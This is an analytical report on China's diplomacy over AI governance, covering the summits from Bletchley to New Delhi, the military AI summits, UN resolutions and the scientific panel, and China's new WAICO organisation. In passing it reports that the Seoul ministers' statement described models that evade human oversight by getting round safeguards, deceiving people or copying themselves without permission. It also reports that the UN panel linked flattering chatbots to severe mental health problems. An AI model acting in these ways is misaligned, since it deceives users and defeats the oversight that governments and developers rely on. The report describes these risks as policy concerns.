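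Truss's argument is strongest for meetings where governments share sensitive information, such as how to get past a model's safeguards. Sunak's is strongest for a general statement about a danger that could come from any country with advanced models. Britain partly followed both. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, Britain invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The Chinese delegation helped agree on what the danger was, but China was absent when a smaller group of leaders then discussed testing frontier models.

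China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. He repeated the line on equal rights to develop and use AI from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU named "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as two sources of danger in frontier AI. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six of the ten paragraphs mention frontier AI, the subject the UK chose for the summit.

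It is harder to tell who asked for the rest, but most delegations could find something in it that they wanted. For the Europeans, there were references to human rights, privacy and bias. For developing countries, there was a sentence welcoming "development-orientated approaches" that could help them build skills and infrastructure. For China and other governments that dislike outside interference, there was a clause letting each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears twice.

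The signatories promised to identify shared risks, build their own policies and support research. China and the United States could both agree to that without changing anything at home.

### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later South Korea and Britain held a second summit, with the same arrangement for China. On 21 May leaders met online and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Ten countries and the EU signed it. They promised to protect "democratic values" and supported work at the UN and the G20, and also at the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, four bodies China doesn't belong to. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they backed cooperation between their AI safety institutes.

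The hosts hadn't invited China to the meeting that adopted these two documents, so neither counts as a Chinese refusal.

The ministers' meeting on 22 May is better evidence, because China was there. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists China among the governments taking part, but not among the 27 countries that adopted the ministers' statement with the EU. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same thing that day. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that Chinese representatives and companies had signed "ministerial and business statements". It is right about the business statements, since the Chinese company Zhipu joined a safety pledge for developers, but the ministers' list of countries that adopted their statement doesn't include China.

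That list opens the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database. The ministers were much more specific about risks than the delegations at Bletchley. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying themselves without permission.

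The signatories also planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and wanted proposals ready before the next summit. They agreed to share test data and develop common guidelines for testing, and they accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models from their own countries. Britain's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), described the result as an agreement by 27 nations to work together on severe AI risks.

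Chinese officials don't seem to have said publicly why China stayed out. The list of risks is an unlikely reason, since TC260 included much the same dangers in its own safety framework four months later. Human rights language is also an unlikely reason, since China accepted it at Bletchley. The phrase "democratic values" probably wasn't the reason either. It appears only in the leaders' declaration, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda all accepted the ministers' text.

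The practical work is a more plausible obstacle. In May 2024 China had no AI safety institute through which to share test data, and it may not have wanted foreign interest in external tests of Chinese models. Pride may also have played a part, since the ministers were following up an agenda that leaders had set the day before without China. These explanations are all inference. Brazil also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and is missing from the Seoul statement, so a single absence may not reflect a strategy. However, Brazil may not have attended, since it isn't on Japan's list of the main participants.

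### Paris, February 2025

France had wider interests than Britain. French officials had told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics at their summit, and President Emmanuel Macron was talking about a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

France and India co-chaired the meeting. The signatories of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* set six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness (a long list of adjectives that includes "safe" and "secure"), innovation without market concentration, work, the environment, and international cooperation. They also agreed to help developing countries build up their own AI. They commended the two earlier summits' role in cooperation on AI safety but didn't repeat the warnings about weapons or loss of control. *AI Action Summit* (2025), in the Indian environmental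 magazine Down To Earth, reported that the summit sidelined discussion of risks.

China signed the statement at the 2025 Paris summit. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that China's special envoy was Zhang Guoqing. Zhang, a vice premier, ranked well above the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. China Daily (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists 64 signatories, including the Vatican.

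The United States and Britain didn't sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and complained about European rules that burden American companies. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, almost certainly meaning China, and gave surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He said that partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

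The speech is the best evidence of why the United States refused, but it wasn't an official explanation. Reuters reported that the US government didn't immediately give one.

Britain's objection was almost the opposite of Vance's. The government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, added that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest, which is too general to explain this particular refusal. The security concern was probably sincere, since ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days later. Refusing may also have been convenient because it kept Britain aligned with Washington.

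China therefore endorsed a text that Britain thought too thin on serious dangers and that Vance's government apparently saw as a step towards regulation. The state-run China Daily quoted analysts who thought the American absence gave Xi's Initiative "greater relevance". *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), a comment piece in a state science newspaper, also contrasted China's signature with the two refusals. Signing gave China a diplomatic advantage, but it had no downside for China or the other signatories, so the signature is weak evidence of how much China cares about any of the six priorities.

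### New Delhi, February 2026

China and nearly everyone else signed the New Delhi Declaration at the fourth summit, the first in the Global South. The declaration had 88 endorsements from countries and organisations by 21 February and three more by the 24th, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes with the text has 92 names, including China, the United States, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

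Governments with many disagreements could all sign because the text requires little of them. The words "risk" and "safety" don't appear in it. "Voluntary" appears ten times, usually to describe a platform or set of principles that the signatories merely "take note" of.

One sentence in the 2026 text seems to be based on the Bletchley declaration of 2023, in which governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" "remains important". The rest of the 2026 text concerns access to computing resources, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. The signatories also promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase that appears in neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts.

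A draft of 10 February, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, matches the final version almost word for word and already includes the reference to sovereignty. Nobody seems, then, to have cut a passage on severe risk at the last minute, though this was a revised draft and an earlier one may have been different.

The sovereignty clause suited both Beijing and Washington, though they mean different things by sovereignty. The American delegation could reject global governance of AI at this summit and still sign the declaration, because it contained none. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week with much investment and few binding commitments. The summit disappointed some people, especially those who had hoped middle powers would gain more influence over AI.

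| Text | Severe risk | Development | Inclusion | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Main subject; 6 of 10 paragraphs mention frontier AI | One sentence on help for developing countries, and mentions of the UN's development goals | "Inclusive" six times, mostly about how governments should cooperate | Not named; "national circumstances" twice |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 6 of 19 paragraphs on safety, with weapons and evasion of oversight | Part of the section on inclusivity | One of three main themes, with 3 paragraphs | Not named |
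| Paris, 2025 | No priority of its own; "safe" and "secure" in a list of adjectives | Help for developing countries to build their own AI | In the title, and the first priority | Not among the six priorities |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | The main subject, with growth, skills and infrastructure | Access to AI in two of seven themes | Named in the preamble |

Over these 27 months the summit texts moved towards China's diplomatic language, with more about access and development and less about dangerous models. China hosted none of the summits, and the hosts' priorities explain more of this shift than Chinese diplomacy does. France wanted investment, and India wanted affordable AI for a large and still fairly poor population. The American government also stopped asking for safety language after January 2025. On severe risk, the declaration China signed in New Delhi is much weaker than what Chinese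 regulators had written for Chinese companies five months earlier.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with the ITU's yearly AI for Good conference (NDTV, 2026, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*). The organisers' two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", so safety is back on the agenda. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading preparations (Swiss Federal Council, 2026, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*).

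As of August 2026, the Swiss planned to hold the 2027 Geneva summit without a meeting of heads of state and government. The reason, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, was the budget of only about six million francs. Having everyone meet at the same level could also avoid excluding China, which was left out of the leaders' meetings at Bletchley and Seoul.

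### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. China joined the United States and about 60 other governments in endorsing a modest "call to action" in favour of using military AI responsibly. China's representative, Tan Jian, told the meeting that countries should oppose seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI and should work through the United Nations.

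China attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but declined to endorse its *Blueprint for Action*. The document covers technical, ethical and operational questions and stresses international law, human oversight and risk assessment, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The blueprint's best-known point is that people, not AI, should make the key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

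The Blueprint that China declined to sign was non-binding and covered far more than nuclear weapons, so an AFP headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (Fortune, 2024), made it sound much stronger than it was. Declining it didn't mean that China wanted AI to control nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden in a bilateral statement that humans should keep control of the decision to use them.

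China's reason for declining is unclear, according to Fox News (2024), which noted that some 30 other countries also declined. The Asia Pacific Foundation says India and Israel were among them and suspects that China had "strategic reasons". China may have disliked a document that Washington and its partners had shaped, and it may also have wanted to say nothing about how its own forces use AI. The first motive would fit Tan's preference for the UN, but neither the organisers nor China has confirmed it.

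Support had shrunk by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its principles. This time the United States, which has the most powerful armed forces, also declined, making China's refusal less remarkable.

### What the record has in common

| Text | What governments would do next | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military, February 2023 | Keep discussing responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
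| Bletchley, November 2023 | Study shared risks | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Link their AI safety institutes | Not invited | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Propose risk thresholds, share test data | Present, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Seoul, military, September 2024 | Apply human oversight and risk assessment to military AI | Declined | Endorsed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Pursue six broad priorities | Endorsed | Declined |
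| A Coruña, military, February 2026 | Apply agreed principles to military AI | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Take note of voluntary schemes | Endorsed | Endorsed |

All of these texts are non-binding, but China has signed only some of them. It was willing to sign a text that named severe risk at Bletchley. In Seoul, it didn't join the ministers' statement even though the statement offered developing countries help with skills and joint research, so a promise of development isn't enough to win its signature.

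China's record fits better with a preference for general texts over specific ones. In both series, China endorsed the opening statement of principle, then stayed out when governments tried to put it into practice. Within a few weeks in February 2026, it declined principles for its armed forces and endorsed a declaration with no specific requirements, so a temporary change in its relations with the West is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

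Since January 2025, the United States has been no more willing than China to accept specific commitments, and in Paris it declined to sign even a general statement.

Eight texts are a small sample, though, and another explanation fits almost as well. The United States and its partners led the processes that produced the specific texts, at least until 2025, so China may have objected to who was in charge rather than to the commitments. Summit records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because no host has yet offered China a full seat in negotiations over a specific text on, say, testing models for help with biological weapons. That could happen in Geneva. If China then signed, the choice of forum would look like the real obstacle, and if it declined again, that explanation would be weaker.

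## What has China sought at the United Nations?

At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats have largely succeeded in making poorer countries' access to AI a main subject of AI governance. China and a large bloc of developing countries also wanted governments to run the UN's new scientific panel on AI, but they did not get this. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024 but now rejects any global governance of the technology.

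### Why the UN suits Beijing

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. This suits Chinese diplomats because they usually negotiate alongside the Group of 77, a bloc that developing countries founded in 1964. The bloc now has 134 members by its own count and issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China". If all its members voted together, they would have more than the two-thirds majority (129 of 193) that the UN Charter requires for important questions.

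Chinese officials also like the language of the UN Charter, which bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members and bars it from intervening in matters that are essentially domestic. When Beijing asks other countries to respect its way of governing AI, it can cite a treaty that nearly all of them have ratified.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, gave the official reason in July 2024, when he called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. That is hard to dispute as a description of the General Assembly, but China is one of five states with a veto in the Security Council, and its diplomats aren't offering to give it up.

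### Two resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265), and China led the July resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311).

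| | 78/265 (American-led) | 78/311 (Chinese-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Wider digital divides, bias, discrimination, less reliable information, loss of privacy, accidents, malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", wider digital divides, racism and bias |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected" |
| Safety measures | Tests before release, reports of faults and misuse, labels on AI content, human oversight | Few details |
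| Obstacles to access | Help poorer countries overcome "structural impediments" | The same, plus a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140 |

The American-led resolution is more specific about danger, but neither text mentions biological weapons or loss of control. The closest reference is a phrase in the American one about "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". So the UN's first two AI resolutions covered severe risks in less detail than the Bletchley Declaration of the previous November.

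The two resolutions differ most on human rights. In March the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. Under that wording, a government whose police used AI to pick out members of an ethnic minority should switch the system off. The July resolution has several general clauses on respecting human rights, but no such instruction. Its Chinese drafters also copied much of the American definition of safe AI but left out "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" appears nowhere in their text.

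China accepted the stronger wording in the March resolution. It wasn't among the draft's first 55 sponsors, but it joined them before the Assembly adopted the text, and the Chinese-led July resolution reaffirms the March one. Perhaps surprisingly, the July text doesn't use the word "sovereignty", referring instead to the Charter and to countries' "national needs, policies and priorities".

The clause on a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" reflects China's complaint about technology restrictions. Ten days before the resolution was adopted without a vote, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu told reporters that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and didn't think such actions made for an inclusive business environment. American diplomats could still support the resolution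 because it doesn't name investment rules or export controls, and because transfer "on mutually agreed terms" doesn't require anyone to hand over anything.

Each government therefore got the other's support for a resolution on its preferred subject. Fu called the resolutions complementary and praised the "positive role" of the United States.

### Who would choose the scientists?

Two months later, the Assembly agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue. It left the details to later talks, which began in January 2025, led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain.

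The main dispute was over control of the panel. In March the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a plenary of government representatives with an elected bureau above the scientists, and "strongly" rejected a selection committee. Governments have a comparable role on the UN's climate panel, where they approve the summary of each big report line by line. They can't easily disown a finding they have approved, but they can weaken it before approving it.

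The first draft, released five days later, proposed two bodies, a committee of 20 experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General and a second body of 40 (Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025)). Researchers at Oxford suggested letting the second body, an advisory council, review the experts' annual report, to balance "scientific independence with political legitimacy" (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025)).

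In May the negotiators replaced this with a single panel of 40 members and a separate committee to appoint them. States would have nominated half of that committee and the Secretary-General the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Three weeks later, under the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would instead propose all 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them.

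*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from Global Partners Digital, a London group that works on human rights and technology, called the June draft a "clear regression" because it gave states more influence over appointments and outsiders a smaller place in the Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China said they couldn't support the draft either, but for nearly the opposite reason. They wanted member states to come first and developing countries to get more help with their own AI policies.

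| Version (2025) | Choice of the 40 members | Military AI | What should follow the Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints; states' nominations get "due consideration" | Outside the Compact's scope | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | Outside the resolution's scope | A separate resolution on AI governance |
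| Fourth revision, 17 July | No reference to states' nominations; at most two members per affiliation | Also outside the activities of both bodies | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | States' nominations are back; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | As in the fourth revision | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The third revision, the United Nations draft of 24 June, looks like the main concession to developing countries. Until then, the Dialogue's agenda had included "capacity gaps" without explanation. The revision expanded this to access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, and it added open-source software and open models to the agenda. All of these additions remained in the final text.

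On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The Assembly adopted a different text almost six weeks later, so a delegation probably did object, though it isn't clear which. The changes offer a hint, because the final version restores the states' nominations and the limit on members of one nationality, both of which the United Nations draft of July had dropped.

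### What the resolution allows

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to reviewing existing research and writing one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus shorter briefs if its members think them necessary. The panel could report how often pre-release tests catch a dangerous ability, but it couldn't tell governments to require such tests.

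The Dialogue meets for no more than two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the second meeting will also try to get governments to agree on priorities. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies during the session that begins in September 2027. Until then, they depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

Neither body may deal with military AI. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses. The same image-recognition model could fall within the panel's remit when a port authority uses it to find smuggled goods, but outside it when a navy uses it to find targets. The drafts don't show who asked for the exclusion, but it had precedents in both 2024 resolutions, so it can't be attributed to China alone. In 2024, Fu said that China broadly supported a separate Assembly resolution on military AI.

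The Group of 77 got much less of its institutional plan than of its agenda. It asked for a panel of governments, but the Assembly created a panel of experts who serve in a personal capacity. It wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations or governance frameworks, and to meet in a fixed location so that poor countries could attend more easily. The Dialogue instead alternates between Geneva and New York. In its statement on adoption, the group said that its flexibility didn't mean it would compromise on capacity-building, its first priority. It also thanked Kenya for negotiating on its behalf over eight months, so the group's demands can't simply be treated as China's.

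The EU was pleased with the result, and its speaker said it had always prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to companies, researchers and campaigners. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, a summary of the meeting, records no American statement on the AI text. At the same meeting, the American delegate demanded a vote on a different resolution and cast the only vote against it. She could have done the same to the AI resolution, but the Assembly adopted it by consensus.

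### The vote on the panel

The United States hardened its position within weeks. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

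When the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts on 12 February 2026, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the organisation should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

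In speeches after the vote, Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement, and the EU asked them to protect their independence. Both requests concerned the panel's methods. China made a request about the panel's subject, asking members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. That is slightly awkward to ask of independent scientists, although the Assembly's resolution had already linked the panel's work to capacity-building.

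The panel's nationality limit allows China no more than two of the 40 seats, the same as the United States. A government that wanted to steer the findings would therefore have to persuade members from other countries.

### The panel's first report

The panel had about three months to write its first report, which it presented in July 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs argue that governments need scientific evidence, but that by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

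The report covers both agendas that had divided the negotiators. On severe risk, the panel found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter users and severe mental health problems. On access, it argued that the gap between countries includes who can influence AI's development as well as who can use it.

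The panel's figures on concentration are awkward for China as well as for the United States. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. At the Geneva meeting, in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a Costa Rican official said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. China speaks in the UN with countries that have almost none of this technology, but its own position is much closer to that of the United States than to theirs.

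Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations. They said recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence, and their mandate would have made it difficult to issue any anyway. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues held later that month, several participants thought the report had helped move the UN's AI debate beyond capacity-building and into safety. That helps supporters of an independent panel, since many governments had wanted the panel to focus on development.

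### Geneva, July 2026

The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026).

The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development is therefore fairly ordinary among governments. The result also suggests that one state, one vote is a limited way to find out what people want, because a government's priorities may differ from those of researchers and campaigners in the same country. However, the people who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample of the public either.

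In the session on gaps in access to AI, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated Beijing's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and asked governments to focus on capacity-building. In Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), digital sovereignty means that countries may choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That definition includes a country's right to buy Chinese technology against Washington's wishes, so it favours Chinese technology much as the White House's version favours American technology.

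The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The European Commission's Roberto Viola wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

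António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further, calling for a global governance system and for safety, especially the safety of children, to be a priority in any future agreement (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)). A co-chair of the next day's session on safe AI recalled that Guterres had also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

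But few speakers at that session expected countries to adopt the same law, and they talked mostly about making different laws work together. Costa Rica proposed starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Japan's representative said his government had compared a G7 code for AI developers with the framework of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and found many more similarities than gaps.

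Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys was less optimistic about shared terms. His firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found it harder than expected. For example, he said, "transparency" in an international standard means that a model's results can be explained, while the EU's AI Act also requires a company to produce evidence such as system logs. A firm could therefore satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Those two rulebooks come from broadly similar traditions, so matching either with the Chinese rules on political content would presumably be harder still.

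### China's own meetings and the autumn of 2026

Chinese diplomats have followed up resolution 78/311 with meetings. China and Zambia lead a "group of friends", the UN's term for an informal circle of interested states, on cooperation in AI capacity-building. They also hosted a high-level meeting to help governments understand AI and share its benefits, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Zambia had also been one of the first sponsors of the American-led resolution, and countries like it have good reason to accept help from both sides.

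On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government presented a white paper entitled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. The title covers far more than AI and reflects China's general complaint that a few rich countries have too much say in international institutions. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports the white paper's launch but is mostly about the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded a month later. Speaking in Shanghai, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

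On 31 July, Fu briefed more than 70 states and international organisations on the Shanghai conference. He listed support for the UN's work on AI governance as part of the same programme as WAICO, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), which relayed a Chinese state media report.

The consensus of 2024 and 2025 broke down in the autumn of 2026, when the Second Committee split 79 to 57, on Mills's count, over Russia's draft on AI governance. Even if all 79 votes had come from the Group of 77, at least 55 of its 134 members would not have voted in favour. The vote doesn't directly measure support for China, because the draft was Russia's, but it suggests that developing countries don't vote as a bloc when a text divides the great powers. Nearly all of them could support help with computing power and skills, but on a contested text they must also weigh their relations with Washington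 and Brussels.

### Is the UN trying to take central control?

The panel and the Dialogue have no power to regulate AI, though the American objection is based on the assumption that the UN wants to do so. At the Geneva session on safe AI, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the Dialogue "is not a top-down platform" and that nobody was trying to merge national approaches into a single model.

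American officials have some reason to worry about what might come later. The Group of 77 and China had asked for a government track in the Dialogue that would include "governance standard-setting". Guterres wants common baselines and a way to verify them, and two of the 2025 drafts provided for a further resolution or a negotiated declaration. If such a process led to binding limits on frontier models, American companies would bear most of the burden, while most of the governments voting for the limits would have no such companies. Kratsios made a broader objection in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that AI can't lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

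This is a stronger argument for negotiating hard over the next text than for opposing a panel of scientists. In 2024 the American government itself asked the Assembly to stress "the urgency of achieving global consensus" on safe AI, and it got a resolution it liked, with China among the sponsors. By 2026 the United States had a different administration, though the UN's powers were the same.

Fu, making China's case, argues that the UN is the right forum because every country belongs to it, and that American restrictions will divide the world's rules and standards. But universal membership doesn't let the UN see what happens inside AI companies. Most of the relevant computing power is in the United States, which rejects UN governance of AI, and most of the rest is in China, which hasn't offered to let UN inspectors test Chinese models. A majority in the General Assembly can put access to AI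 on the agenda, but it can't make either country open its laboratories or share its chips.

### Does the UN's language protect China's controls at home?

Alex Colville argues that Chinese safety standards protect the Communist Party first, and this criticism can also apply to China's diplomacy. If UN texts keep affirming sovereignty and national priorities, Chinese officials can tell foreign critics of censorship or surveillance that the world has agreed to leave such matters to each state.

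Some of the record supports this. The resolution China drafted leaves out privacy and has weaker language on rights than the American one. The Group of 77 and China wanted a body of governments to oversee the scientists, which could have softened a finding about, say, police use of facial recognition. They also wanted governments to lead the policy discussions while companies, researchers and campaigners supplied technical and ethical advice. According to Global Partners Digital, this left limited room for outsiders to participate meaningfully. Chinese campaigners have few ways to challenge their government at home, so a UN forum where governments have most of the say is a real loss to them.

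But the texts the Assembly adopted do little to protect censorship. China co-sponsored the March 2024 resolution, which calls on states to stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law and lists damage to "access to information" among the risks. It also joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, which puts human rights and human oversight on the Dialogue's agenda and fills the panel with independent experts. A government whose main aim was to protect its controls would be expected to have fought harder over these clauses, or at least to have declined to co-sponsor the first resolution.

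Governments that do not censor also appeal to sovereignty. Many members of the Group of 77 are former colonies with their own reasons to distrust rules written abroad, and some of them are democracies. In February 2026, the American delegate began her objection to the scientific panel with the words "With sovereignty in mind".

The charge is partly right. Chinese officials can answer criticism by appealing to sovereignty, and they have pushed for UN bodies in which governments would face less criticism. But China's controls on AI don't depend on the UN. Its first rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, seven months before the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, and that resolution was non-binding, so it could not authorise or overturn them.

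## Why did China found its own AI organisation, and what can it do?

China says it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to help developing countries get access to AI. It probably also wants customers for its technology and a forum that the United States can't obstruct. By November 2026, 38 states had signed the founding agreement, but China was still setting the organisation up. Published descriptions of the agreement mention cooperation and common standards, but none mentions a power to bind members.

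### From proposal to signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC, the yearly AI conference in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Officials can hardly have prepared Li's proposal in three days, although it looked like a reply.

China's official reason for founding the organisation is that developing countries had asked for help to bridge "the digital and intelligent divide", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, instead emphasised that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

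Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next WAIC opened, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement in Shanghai with ministers and envoys from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xi called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" in the same speech in which he warned of loss of control, Xinhua reported.

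China founded WAICO even though its diplomats insist that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, while Klerk, a Russian business news site, reports that it will use the UN as its "central platform". Both descriptions can be true, since an independent organisation can follow the UN Charter and work with UN agencies without answering to the General Assembly.

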